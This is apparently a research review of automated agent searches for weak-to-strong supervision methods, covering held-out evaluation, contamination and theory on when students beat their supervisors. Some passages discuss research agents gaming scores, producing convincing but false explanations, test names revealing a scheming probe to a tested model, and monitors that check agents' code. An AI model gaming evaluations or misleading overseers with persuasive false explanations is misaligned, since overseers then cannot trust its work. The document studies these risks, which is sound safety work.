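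The April search also used only Qwen models. The experiments with random rewards show that a large gain can be confined mostly to one model family, although family doesn't fully explain the gains, because the later OLMo-2 checkpoint also improved. Those experiments did not involve weak labels, so they don't show that the agents' methods depend on the Qwen family.

A search on small models can discard a method that works on large ones. For example, Burns and colleagues' confidence loss made smaller students slightly worse and helped the largest ones most. Agents that saw scores only from small students would probably have dropped it, so a later test on large models would not have included it.

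### Counting datasets instead of items

Suppose a method beats plain training by an average of 0.2 PGR on five held-out datasets, and the gain varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average is 0.3/√5, or about 0.13. With five values, a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction, from −0.17 to 0.57. This interval includes zero, so the experimenter can't tell a true gain of 0.2 from no gain.

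Adding test items barely helps. If σ is the standard deviation between datasets, τ is the error within each dataset from having a limited number of items, and D is the number of datasets, then:

standard error = √((σ² + τ²) / D)

With σ = 0.3, τ = 0.06 and five datasets, the standard error is 0.137. Using ten times as many items per dataset would reduce it only to 0.134, while doubling the number of datasets would reduce it to 0.097. An observed gain of 0.2 becomes statistically significant with 12 datasets. The experimenter needs about 20 datasets for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

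The right standard error depends on whether the results are meant to apply to new datasets. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that researchers should adjust for clusters, or groups of related observations, when the population they care about includes clusters missing from their sample. Here each dataset is a cluster. Researchers who care only about the five datasets they tested can treat every item as a separate observation, but if they want to know whether a method will work on a new dataset, each dataset counts as one observation and they have only five.

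The difference can be large even within a single benchmark, where several questions may concern the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on two popular benchmarks, accounting for these groups of questions could more than triple the standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The multiplier of 2.8 above comes from the t-distribution, which corrects for the small sample but still assumes that gains follow roughly a bell curve.

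The same problem is worse for model families, because researchers rarely have many of them. With two held-out families, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gain across families extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction. Testing on two families can reveal an obvious failure, but two are too few to estimate how a method will do on a third.

Some change in ranking is normal even without overfitting. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tabular datasets that include text, treats its datasets as random draws from a larger population. The rankings from two benchmarks of the same size agree less with each other than either does with the population ranking, because each has its own sampling error. If the winner of a search comes third on held-out datasets, that alone is weak evidence of overfitting.

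Some evidence also suggests that rankings carry over fairly well. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared algorithms on hospital records, and its conclusions about which algorithm was better agreed between settings 76 to 92 per cent of the time. But it used only two datasets, and agreement would probably be lower for methods that agents had selected for their scores on one of them.

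When some of the held-out datasets are related, counting wins may be safer than averaging margins. In 282 comparisons from the papers on SMOTE, datasets from the same source tended to produce margins of similar size, but wins and losses did not cluster by source.

### Earlier experiments with held-out units

Burns and colleagues held GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development, and they tuned hyperparameters only on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets. The confidence loss still helped most with the largest student. However, GPT-4 belonged to the same family as the smaller models, and every language task had a yes-or-no answer, so the test did not cover new model families or answer formats.

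The maximum weight of the confidence loss also depended on scale. A strict hold-out would require a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing such a setting on an unseen model.

DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed for domain generalization, shows why that rule matters. In this field, a model learns from several versions of a task, such as recognising objects in photographs and paintings, and then has to handle an unseen version, such as cartoons. Researchers had published many methods that they said beat plain training on the pooled data, but they chose hyperparameters in different ways and sometimes did not say how.

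DomainBed compared plain training with eight of these methods on seven image datasets. For each test, the researchers tried 20 randomly chosen settings of every method and applied the same three rules for choosing among them. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy on the unseen versions, along with results for Colored MNIST, the dataset on which the choice of rule mattered most for a method called invariant risk minimization (IRM).

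| Data used to choose settings | Plain training, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back items from the training versions | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training version held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Labelled items from the test version | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

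When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose every method's settings by the same rule, no method beat plain training by more than one point on average. On Colored MNIST, IRM led by 11.7 points when they chose settings with labels from the test version, but its lead disappeared when they used held-back items from the training versions. They conclude that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. They add that their results do not refute the earlier papers, since their plain training also benefited from a larger network and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

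Hambardzumyan and colleagues built a hold-out into their search protocol. Their agents train on 80 per cent of the labelled data and see scores from another 10 per cent, whose labels stay hidden. The system chooses the final solution on the last 10 per cent, which plays no part in the search, and measures the result on a separate test set. They estimate that this protocol raised the agents' leaderboard percentile by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, though the averages in their results table imply slightly larger gains of 15.0 and 19.7. The selection data contributed little to this gain, and because it came from the same source as the search data, it could not have exposed solutions that relied on a pattern common to both.

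At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to discover DiscoRL, a rule by which reinforcement learning agents learn from experience. They first ran the search on 57 Atari games and tested the resulting rule on two unseen collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search and tested the old and new rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules performed well in unseen environments, and searching with more numerous and more varied environments produced better rules.

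Reinforcement learning rules discovered by earlier searches had performed worse in unseen environments. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* that the choice of training tasks affects this drop in performance. They searched only on simple grid worlds, with automatically selected levels, and their rule significantly outperformed an earlier one on Atari games.

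Variety may also have helped the research agent whose instructions Goldie and colleagues tuned. In areas of machine learning that the tuning had not covered, the agent's Elo rating (as used in chess) on hidden datasets rose from 983 with instructions tuned on one task to 994, 1,000 and 1,024 with 5, 10 and 30 tasks. The intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap, so the trend is only suggestive. Ratings did not rise steadily on the datasets the agent could see while it worked, so those scores alone would have misrepresented the benefit.

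### Mean, geometric mean or worst case

The choice of winner can depend on how researchers combine scores from several datasets. Suppose two methods have these PGRs on five held-out datasets:

| | Scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Method B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Method A has the better mean and does better on four of the five datasets, but Method B does better on the other two measures. The mean suits a developer who can check results and drop a method where it fails. But without gold labels, nobody would know which tasks were like the fifth dataset, which is a reason to prefer B for oversight.

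The geometric mean is very sensitive to low scores. If A's last score were 0.15 instead of 0.05, its geometric mean would rise to 0.61, overtaking B's. Test noise alone could easily produce a change of that size. The geometric mean also breaks down when a student does worse than its supervisor, because PGR is then negative.

A method's worst score tends to fall as more datasets are added, even though the method hasn't changed. If PGR varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest of five scores will be about 0.35 below the mean on average, and the lowest of 20 about 0.56 below. Researchers should therefore compare worst scores only on the same datasets.

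Some benchmarks count losses as zero when averaging improvements. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) does this for research agents across 18 machine learning tasks. Under that rule, a method that gains 0.4 on half the tasks and loses 0.4 on the other half averages 0.2 instead of zero. The paper also reports how often each agent beats the others, a measure that still reflects losses. For oversight methods, a sensible report would give the mean with losses included and the number of datasets on which the student fell below its supervisor.

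### How held-out data wears out

A held-out set loses value each time its scores influence the next method, and after several rounds it has become part of the search. This can happen even if agents never see the scores, because researchers may read them and change the agents' instructions.

Publishing a dataset also makes it less reliable as a test, because its contents can enter the training data of later models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the problems in MATH-500 from the first 60 per cent of each problem, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards had seemed to work well on MATH-500, but according to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME competition, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains.

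Memorised test items are only one possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen base models were much less accurate with the official chat template. Much of their apparent gain from training was a return to the accuracy they had without the template. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled but agrees that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

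In an automated search, contamination can also affect the research agent. If its training data included text about a dataset, the agent may have learned the dataset's quirks, or even some of its labels, before it submits anything. Held-out data should therefore be newer than the training data of both the agent and the student. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their benchmark exposes it to this problem, and plan a private version built on datasets they have not named publicly.

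Replacing worn-out datasets is expensive when people have to supply the labels. Suppose training and testing the supervisor, student and ceiling on a new chat dataset takes 6,000 comparisons, each judged by three raters. At an assumed $1 per judgement, the labels would cost $18,000, as much as the whole April search. Replacing four such datasets a year would cost $72,000. Maths problems and programs are cheaper to label because software can check many of the answers.

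Rotation also makes results harder to compare over time, since a higher score may reflect easier datasets. Researchers can limit this problem by replacing only a few datasets at once and rerunning one or two old methods on the new ones. The retired datasets can still be used for searching, as ProcGen and DMLab-30 were in the second search by Oh and colleagues.

### A protocol for a weak-to-strong search

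A search could use three pools, with 22 datasets from 22 different sources. The numbers and model families below are only examples.

| Pool | Datasets | Model pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Six: two each for chat preference, maths verification and science questions | A small Qwen pair and a small Llama pair | Agents submit freely and see one average score |
| Selection | Four: one more for each of those task types, plus coding verification | A small OLMo pair | Researchers score ten finalists once and choose a winner |
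| Final | Twelve: six of the task types used in the search and six of new types, such as chess and the factual accuracy of summaries | A small Gemma pair, a small Mistral pair, and a Qwen pair with a much larger student | Researchers score the winner once |

The search pool is varied because agents that optimize for a single benchmark tend to find methods that fail elsewhere. The selection pool should matter more than it did for Hambardzumyan and colleagues, because it contains new datasets and a new model family rather than more items from the same source.

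The final pool helps researchers work out why a method fails. The large Qwen pair comes from a familiar family but at a new scale, while the other two pairs come from new families at a familiar scale. If a method works on the six familiar task types but not on the six new ones, the task type is the likely cause. Wen and colleagues' trial on Claude Sonnet 4 did not allow such comparisons.

The researchers freeze the code before opening the final pool. They may adapt prompt wording and answer format to each new dataset, using a template they wrote in advance. The method may also select its hyperparameters from up to 20 settings, but only by a rule that needs no gold labels, such as agreement with weak labels on a validation set. Nobody may add or remove components. Every baseline gets the same allowance.

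To estimate how well a method could do with ideal settings, researchers can tune it with gold labels on separate validation items. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method 20 such validation queries and recommend marking the results clearly. These results aren't evidence of transfer, because an overseer without gold labels could not have chosen the same settings.

The final comparison includes the winner, plain training, the best earlier method and a well-written zero-shot prompt. With 12 datasets, three model pairs and three seeds, the three trained methods need 324 student runs. Supervisors and ceilings need another 216. At two GPU-hours per run, the total would be 1,080 GPU-hours. Larger students would take longer, and a method that combines many students would need several times as many hours.

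The researchers open the final pool once per search. If the winning method fails, they publish the failure and may not adjust the method and try again on the same pool. After each opening they replace four of the 12 datasets, so none of the original datasets remain after three searches.

They also decide in advance what will count as transfer. They average each dataset's results over model pairs and seeds, which leaves 12 gains over plain training. A reasonable standard would have these requirements:

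- The 95 per cent interval for the mean gain lies above zero.
- The mean gain is positive for each model pair.
- The student falls below its supervisor on at most one dataset.
- The winner beats both the earlier method and the prompt on average.

With a standard deviation of 0.3 between datasets, the interval extends about 0.19 in each direction, so the mean gain has to be at least that large to pass the statistical test. Suppose the mean gain is 0.35 on familiar task types and 0.15 on new ones. The overall mean of 0.25 passes. But each group has only six datasets, so its interval extends about 0.31 in each direction, and only the gain on familiar task types is distinguishable from zero. The researchers could report transfer to new datasets, but not to new types of task.

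### Tasks without known answers

One objection to the protocol is that it shows only that a method transfers from some tasks with known answers to others. Every task in the search and the final pool has gold labels, but the tasks that matter most for oversight do not.

The objection is correct about sampling. A standard error across datasets describes the population the datasets came from, and if every added dataset has an answer key, the sample still includes none without one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about their field, where every method relies on an untestable assumption about what stays the same between the training data and new data.

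The test can still rule methods out. If a method fails on a new dataset with known answers, there is little reason to trust it on tasks where nobody can check the answers. A pass is more informative when the held-out tasks, apart from having known answers, resemble the target tasks. Experiments with known answers can be too easy because the student model has already read the answers, the tasks are unusually clear-cut, or small models' errors are easier to correct than people's. Researchers can vary each of these factors separately.

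Burns and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis. For example, they suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models and checking whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. Researchers could also use questions whose answers become known only after the method has run, such as how an unfinished experiment will turn out. Neither the student nor the research agent could have read those answers, and nobody could have tuned the method on them.

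If a method's gain stayed about the same as the tasks became less clear-cut and the supervisors more human, it would be more reasonable to expect the gain to continue on tasks without answers. If the gain shrank steadily, that would be a warning, which an average over all the datasets would hide. Applying the results to tasks without answers would still be an extrapolation, because somebody can eventually check even a question whose answer is delayed.

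## High scores and knowing why a method works

How far to trust that extrapolation depends partly on whether anyone knows why the method works. In an automated search, an agent can raise PGR from 0.2 to 0.9 without anyone being able to explain the gain.

### The argument from missing labels

The argument that a high score is not enough has three premises:

1. People want oversight methods for tasks that have no gold labels, so nobody can measure how well a method works there.
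2. A gain on labelled tasks is a reason to expect a gain on unlabelled ones only if whatever produced it is present in both.
3. To check whether it is present, researchers have to know what it was.

Burns and colleagues similarly say that aligning superhuman models in high-stakes settings will require an extremely high degree of trust. They say strong benchmark results alone won't justify that trust, and researchers will also have to understand when and why their methods work. Their open questions include what makes a concept easy to elicit and whether researchers can estimate a student model's error on new data without labels.

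EM posterior, one of the methods from the April search, corrects weak labels using the strong model's own preferences. A researcher who knows this can examine those preferences on a new task, but wouldn't know what to examine from the method's score of 0.78 alone.

Gold labels are available for some uses of these methods. Burns and colleagues point out that weak supervision would already be convenient for aligning today's models. A company could train on cheap labels and pay experts to check a sample of the results, which would show whether the method worked. The argument applies only where experts can't make that check.

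Under the second premise, a method could still succeed on a new task for some unrelated reason, but nobody could count on that luck. Most of the disagreement is about whether checking requires an explanation.

### Engineering without theory

Many technologies worked before anyone understood them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. In AI, general methods that use more computing power have often beaten methods built on human understanding of a subject. For example, Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion in 1997, relied heavily on brute-force search.

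In both cases, people could see failures because patients stayed in pain or the computer lost the game. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about science as a whole. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and later experiments showed that they were wrong. Alignment researchers can't learn as safely from their worst mistakes, because one such mistake could be deploying a misaligned AI. The history of engineering therefore supports using unexplained methods where failures are visible and tolerable, which excludes the most important oversight tasks.

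Broad hold-out tests are a better substitute for an explanation. If a method works on many datasets, task types and model families, whatever it depends on must be common, so the next task probably has it too. Explanations can also be wrong, and a failed hold-out test can reveal this. A broad test may be enough for new tasks that resemble the tested ones.

All the test tasks have answer keys, so even a broad test can miss a method's dependence on something that such tasks share. Knowing why a method works reduces the number of differences between tasks that researchers have to worry about. For example, if a method depends only on the strong model's preferences being mostly right, it doesn't matter whether the task is about chess or medicine.

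### What ablations can explain

Agents might also be able to explain why their methods work with little extra work. In an ablation, a researcher removes or restricts one part of a method and measures the result again. Wen and colleagues say their agents usually ran extensive ablations during the search and had already removed most of the parts that did nothing.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the August follow-up, applied the idea to a whole search. The researchers repeated, under different restrictions, a search in which agents tried to make a small model less sycophantic. One important ingredient was self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself.

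| What the agents could use | Share of gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with any data they could build | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning plus self-distillation, with any data they could build | 18.7% |
| Any kind of training or intervention | 26.4% |

Freedom to build data made little difference by itself. Self-distillation accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the first and last rows. The best unrestricted method also used self-distillation, but first edited the frozen copy's internal activity to make that copy less sycophantic. Chen and colleagues treat this as a case study because it covers one problem and one model, with one run for each restriction.

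An ablation of this kind shows which part of a method matters on one testbed, but not which property of the testbed makes it matter. Transfer depends on that property, and researchers have to vary the task as well to find it. For example, they could make the strong model's initial preferences steadily less accurate and record the point at which EM posterior stops helping. With models as small as those in the April experiment, each training run would take under two hours, so agents could map such limits for many methods. Researchers would still need to explain why a method works, but finding the explanation would take much less effort.

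### A theorem about disagreement

A mathematical theory can state the conditions for success exactly. The main result of this kind comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It concerns tasks where the answer is a number, such as a quality score, and it relates three quantities:

- The weak error is the average squared difference between the supervisor's answers and the true ones.
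- The student error is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the true ones.
- The disagreement, which the paper calls misfit, is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

Under certain conditions:

student error ≤ weak error − disagreement

The student therefore beats its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement. Anyone can measure the disagreement without gold labels.

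The conditions require that the set of functions the student can learn contains the true function and is convex, meaning that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. Training must also find the function in this set that is closest to the supervisor's.

Suppose two chatbot replies say the same thing in different words, and both deserve 6 out of 10. The supervisor is swayed by style and gives them 9 and 5. The strong model represents the two replies identically, so the student has to give them the same score, and the closest it can get to the supervisor's scores is 7 for both. The middle column of the table shows the result. The last column shows the case where the replies did deserve 9 and 5.

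| | True scores 6 and 6 | True scores 9 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's scores | 9 and 5 | 9 and 5 |
| Student's scores | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 |
| Weak error | 5 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 4 | 4 |
| Student error | 1 | 4 |

In the middle column, the student error is exactly 5 − 4 = 1. The student is the point in its set nearest to the supervisor. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so a form of Pythagoras' theorem applies to the squared distances.

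The theorem does not apply in the last column, because the student can't give the two replies different scores and so can't learn the truth. All of the disagreement is a loss there. The supervisor and the student give the same scores in both columns, so nobody could tell the two cases apart without gold labels or some other knowledge of the task. But the theorem does show that researchers need to know whether the differences the strong model ignores are irrelevant.

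It also matters whether the set of functions the student can learn is convex. Suppose the true scores are again 6 and 6, and the student can learn only two functions, one that gives 6 and 6 and one that gives 10 and 4. Training selects the second because it is closer to the supervisor's 9 and 5. The student error is then 10, twice the weak error of 5, even though the student could have learned the true scores. If the student could also learn weighted averages of the two functions, training would select the one that gives 8.8 and 4.6, for an error of 4.9.

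Charikar and colleagues tested the relationship on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. In both, the gain was close to the disagreement. The case in the last column of the table also occurred in their experiments, when they pretrained both models on very little data. The smaller model learned the better representation, and the disagreement then measured how much worse the larger model did as a student.

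### Where the assumptions fail for language models

The set of functions is convex if researchers freeze a model and train only a final linear layer to predict a number. Fine-tuning usually changes other parts of the model, which breaks convexity. The standard last step in classification, which converts a model's outputs into probabilities, also breaks it.

A second theorem in the same paper covers a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of weak labels, but it adds error terms. One of these shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. These terms can matter in practice. On one of the molecule datasets, the student error exceeded the weak error minus the disagreement for all eight supervisors. The best student had an error of 1.07, while the formula without the extra terms gives a maximum of 0.90.

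The theorem also gives no guarantee when a student can copy its supervisor perfectly, because their disagreement is then zero. A large language model can come close to perfect copying if it trains for long enough. Its advantage over the supervisor may therefore depend on when training stops, which the theorem doesn't cover.

A student's predictions may also improve without raising PGR, because PGR usually counts correct answers. A student that lowers the probability it assigns to a wrong answer from 90 to 60 per cent has a smaller squared error but still gives the wrong answer.

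### Newer theory

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) later relaxed some of these assumptions. It extended the result to classification and avoided assuming a convex set by considering weighted averages of several strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) dropped both the convexity assumption and the assumption that the student can learn the truth. They imagined repeating the whole experiment many times with different training data and random choices, so that each student could have come from many different supervisors. If the student's predictions are close to the average prediction of those supervisors, it will beat a typical one of them by about as much as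 they disagree.

This bias–variance account divides the supervisors' error into variance, which changes from one repetition to the next, and bias, which they share. Averaging removes variance but leaves bias. The guarantee therefore covers random mistakes best, but the errors that matter most in human oversight are those that most people share. The average is also usually impossible to compute, though the theory supports some practical steps, such as combining several supervisors and encouraging the student to be confident.

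In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), disagreement counts against the student:

student error ≤ (√weak error + √disagreement)²

This bound doesn't assume that the student can learn the truth. In the example with two replies, it allows a student error of up to 17.9 when the true scores are 6 and 6, far above the actual error of 1. When the true scores are 9 and 5, it allows an error of up to 4, which equals the student's actual error. The two bounds are compatible. Disagreement can be entirely a gain or entirely a loss, and telling which requires further assumptions.

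Osooli and colleagues also looked for warning signs that the student is confidently wrong about items on which the supervisor is unsure. In tests of four training procedures on two datasets, the best indicator was how much the student's confidence varied. They suggest using this variation as an early warning, but they define confidence as the student's preference for the reply that people chose, so measuring it their way requires gold labels.

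Other theories attribute the gain to pre-training. In the mathematical model in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student can beat even a well-tuned supervisor if pre-training gave it features better suited to the task. *Discrepancies are Virtue* finds larger gains when the two models' features overlap less. Where the features do overlap, the student inherits the supervisor's random errors no matter how many weak labels it is trained on.

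Before training saved checkpoints of real models on weak labels, Yao and colleagues also measured how accurately a linear probe could read the right answer from each checkpoint's internal activity. Probe accuracy predicted the checkpoint's performance after this training better than its pre-training loss did, and in one set of tests it explained about 90 per cent of the variation. The tests covered only preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is unclear whether the same holds for maths or code.

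### Predicting which methods transfer

None of these papers analyses the agents' methods. Most of the theory describes a student that trains directly on its supervisor's labels, while the agents' methods correct the labels, filter them or combine many students. The theories could help researchers choose what to measure on a new task, but measuring the most useful quantities, such as probe accuracy and weak error, requires gold labels.

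Wen and colleagues give a much simpler explanation, and the most useful one so far. They attribute the failures on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 to methods that relied on the strong model's untrained preferences when those were poor or weak. They worked this out afterwards, but could have seen the problem on Sonnet 4 before training, because measuring how strongly a model prefers one answer requires no gold labels. This explanation can therefore be used to rule out transfer without labels, but not to confirm it, since strong preferences can be wrong.

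Burns and colleagues list other properties that researchers might check without labels. A good student should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, need only small changes to the original model, and give consistent answers. But these checks are less informative once a search optimizes for them. For example, the method that scored 0.93 in April trains the student directly for consistency, so the student's consistency is now little evidence that its verdicts are right.

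### Complexity and research taste

A method made of 20 tricks stacked together is harder to explain and more likely to fit only one dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore tracked complexity during the April search, using lines of code, lines of pseudocode and a rating by Claude. All three rose with PGR at first, but later PGR kept rising while complexity barely changed.

The August study found a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of each method's written description from 1 to 100, and the ratings rose over time for all ten problems. Later methods also scored higher, but when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. The agents apparently added parts that did little to improve the score. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it is unclear whether either pattern holds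 generally.

A simple method isn't necessarily a good one either. The agents' trick of marking the most common maths answer as correct takes only a few lines of code.

Wen and colleagues also question whether agents need research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. They suggest that trying a wide variety of ideas might work just as well, if the only measure of taste is how well the chosen directions turn out. They give the example of estimating the probability that each label is correct, which sounds elegant but might do worse than simple self-distillation.

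Trying everything is reasonable when a search can score each method. But on tasks without gold labels, somebody has to choose between methods before seeing any results, and may never see them. Trying everything doesn't help there, so they have to rely on some form of judgement instead.

### "Alien science"

Wen and colleagues use the phrase "alien science" for ideas that people would not have considered. Their example is overlap density, although it shares its name and aim with an earlier published method. They say the agents' ideas are still understandable, and that understanding and checking an idea takes them far less time than coming up with it would.

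They expect this to change if training rewards only results. Agents might then produce methods that work but that nobody can verify, and research would become a matter of raising scores. As a remedy, they propose legibility training, which would teach agents to produce work that people can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that legibility would be enough. Rewarding clear explanations is another form of training on human approval, so it could produce explanations that are clear, convincing and false. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make and may not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test for hidden motives "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

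Rewarding explanations for being useful instead of pleasant to read could reduce this risk. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar for summarizing large bodies of research. A separate agent reads only the summary and tries to predict the conclusions of the original work. An explanation of an oversight method could be tested the same way, by having a reader use it to predict the results of ablations they haven't seen. A persuasive but false explanation would usually lead to bad predictions.

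### Explanations written before the results

Agents in the August study had to write a short paper, called a mini-paper, before training. Each one described the method, the reasons it might work, at least five related works, the data and the training settings. One automated monitor checked the code for rule-breaking. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper left out an important detail.

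The system then froze the paper so the agent could not alter it after seeing the score. Chen and colleagues intended this to keep the methods understandable and to stop agents from inventing a justification afterwards. It also left a record of failed ideas, which published research usually omits.

The best method for reducing deception addressed a small model's tendency to repeat false statements from its prompt. The agent trained the model on pairs of examples that differed only in whether the planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. According to the mini-paper, this would force the model to respond to whether a statement was true instead of learning to contradict everything. The method closed 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks used in the search.

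That score shows that the method worked on those benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence for the explanation, because the same training might have helped for another reason. A direct test would be to remove the true statements from the training data. If the explanation is right, the model should then start to contradict true statements. The mini-papers didn't have to include predictions like this. Adding one would take the agent a few sentences and one more training run of about half an hour. An explanation that passed the test would be a better guide to where the method might transfer.

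Freezing the papers doesn't remove selection effects, because some methods will still score well by chance, and each will come with an explanation written in advance.

### Bootstrapping to tasks without checkable answers

Wen and colleagues claim that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers use success on tasks with a score to make progress on tasks without one. Suppose agents find a method that reliably makes students better than their supervisors on every kind of task researchers can check. Researchers could then use it to train a model on their own flawed judgements of, say, which safety experiments are convincing. The model would judge experiments better than the researchers do, and could help supervise research that has no answer key.

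This plan is appealing because it needs only one general method. Researchers wouldn't have to run a new search or find gold labels for every task. They could also test the method on tasks that become gradually harder to judge, with experts providing the answers for as long as they can. The method doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, since the alternative is to rely on the same flawed judgements without correction.

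Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can directly measure whether success on easy-to-supervise tasks carries over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. In their example, researchers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent could predict their results very well and still design bad tests. Their argument is about training research agents in general, but it applies equally to a weak-to-strong method that researchers chose for its PGR.

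They think researchers could solve this either by understanding generalization well enough to predict it or by finding a better way to evaluate the hard task itself. The second option is circular for the bootstrapping plan, because the plan offers the weak-to-strong method as the better way to evaluate hard tasks. Some other form of oversight would have to confirm that the method works.

More evidence of the same kind may add less than it appears to. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all seem to show that a model is safe but share one assumption, so all ten fail if that assumption is wrong. A dozen successful hold-out tests would be misleading in the same way if the method works only on tasks clear-cut enough to have an answer key.

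Supporters of bootstrapping can reply that indirect evidence still counts. Scientists routinely draw conclusions about things they can't observe. Bowkis and colleagues themselves recommend experiments on substitutes for the hard tasks, such as recently completed research projects. If later results repeatedly confirmed that a method had improved judgements about unfinished research, ignoring that record would be unreasonable.

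That reply is persuasive when the method has a modest role. If the method helps rank research ideas, for example, people will eventually find out which ideas worked, and a bad ranking wastes some time and money.

A record of high scores is less persuasive when models form a chain in which each helps to supervise the next. If each step has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, a chain of ten steps has only a 35 per cent chance of working throughout. An undetected early error could also affect every later judgement, including the decision to deploy a powerful model. For that use, high scores would need to be backed by an explanation of why the method works, and that explanation would itself need to have survived tests. So far none of the agents' methods has one.
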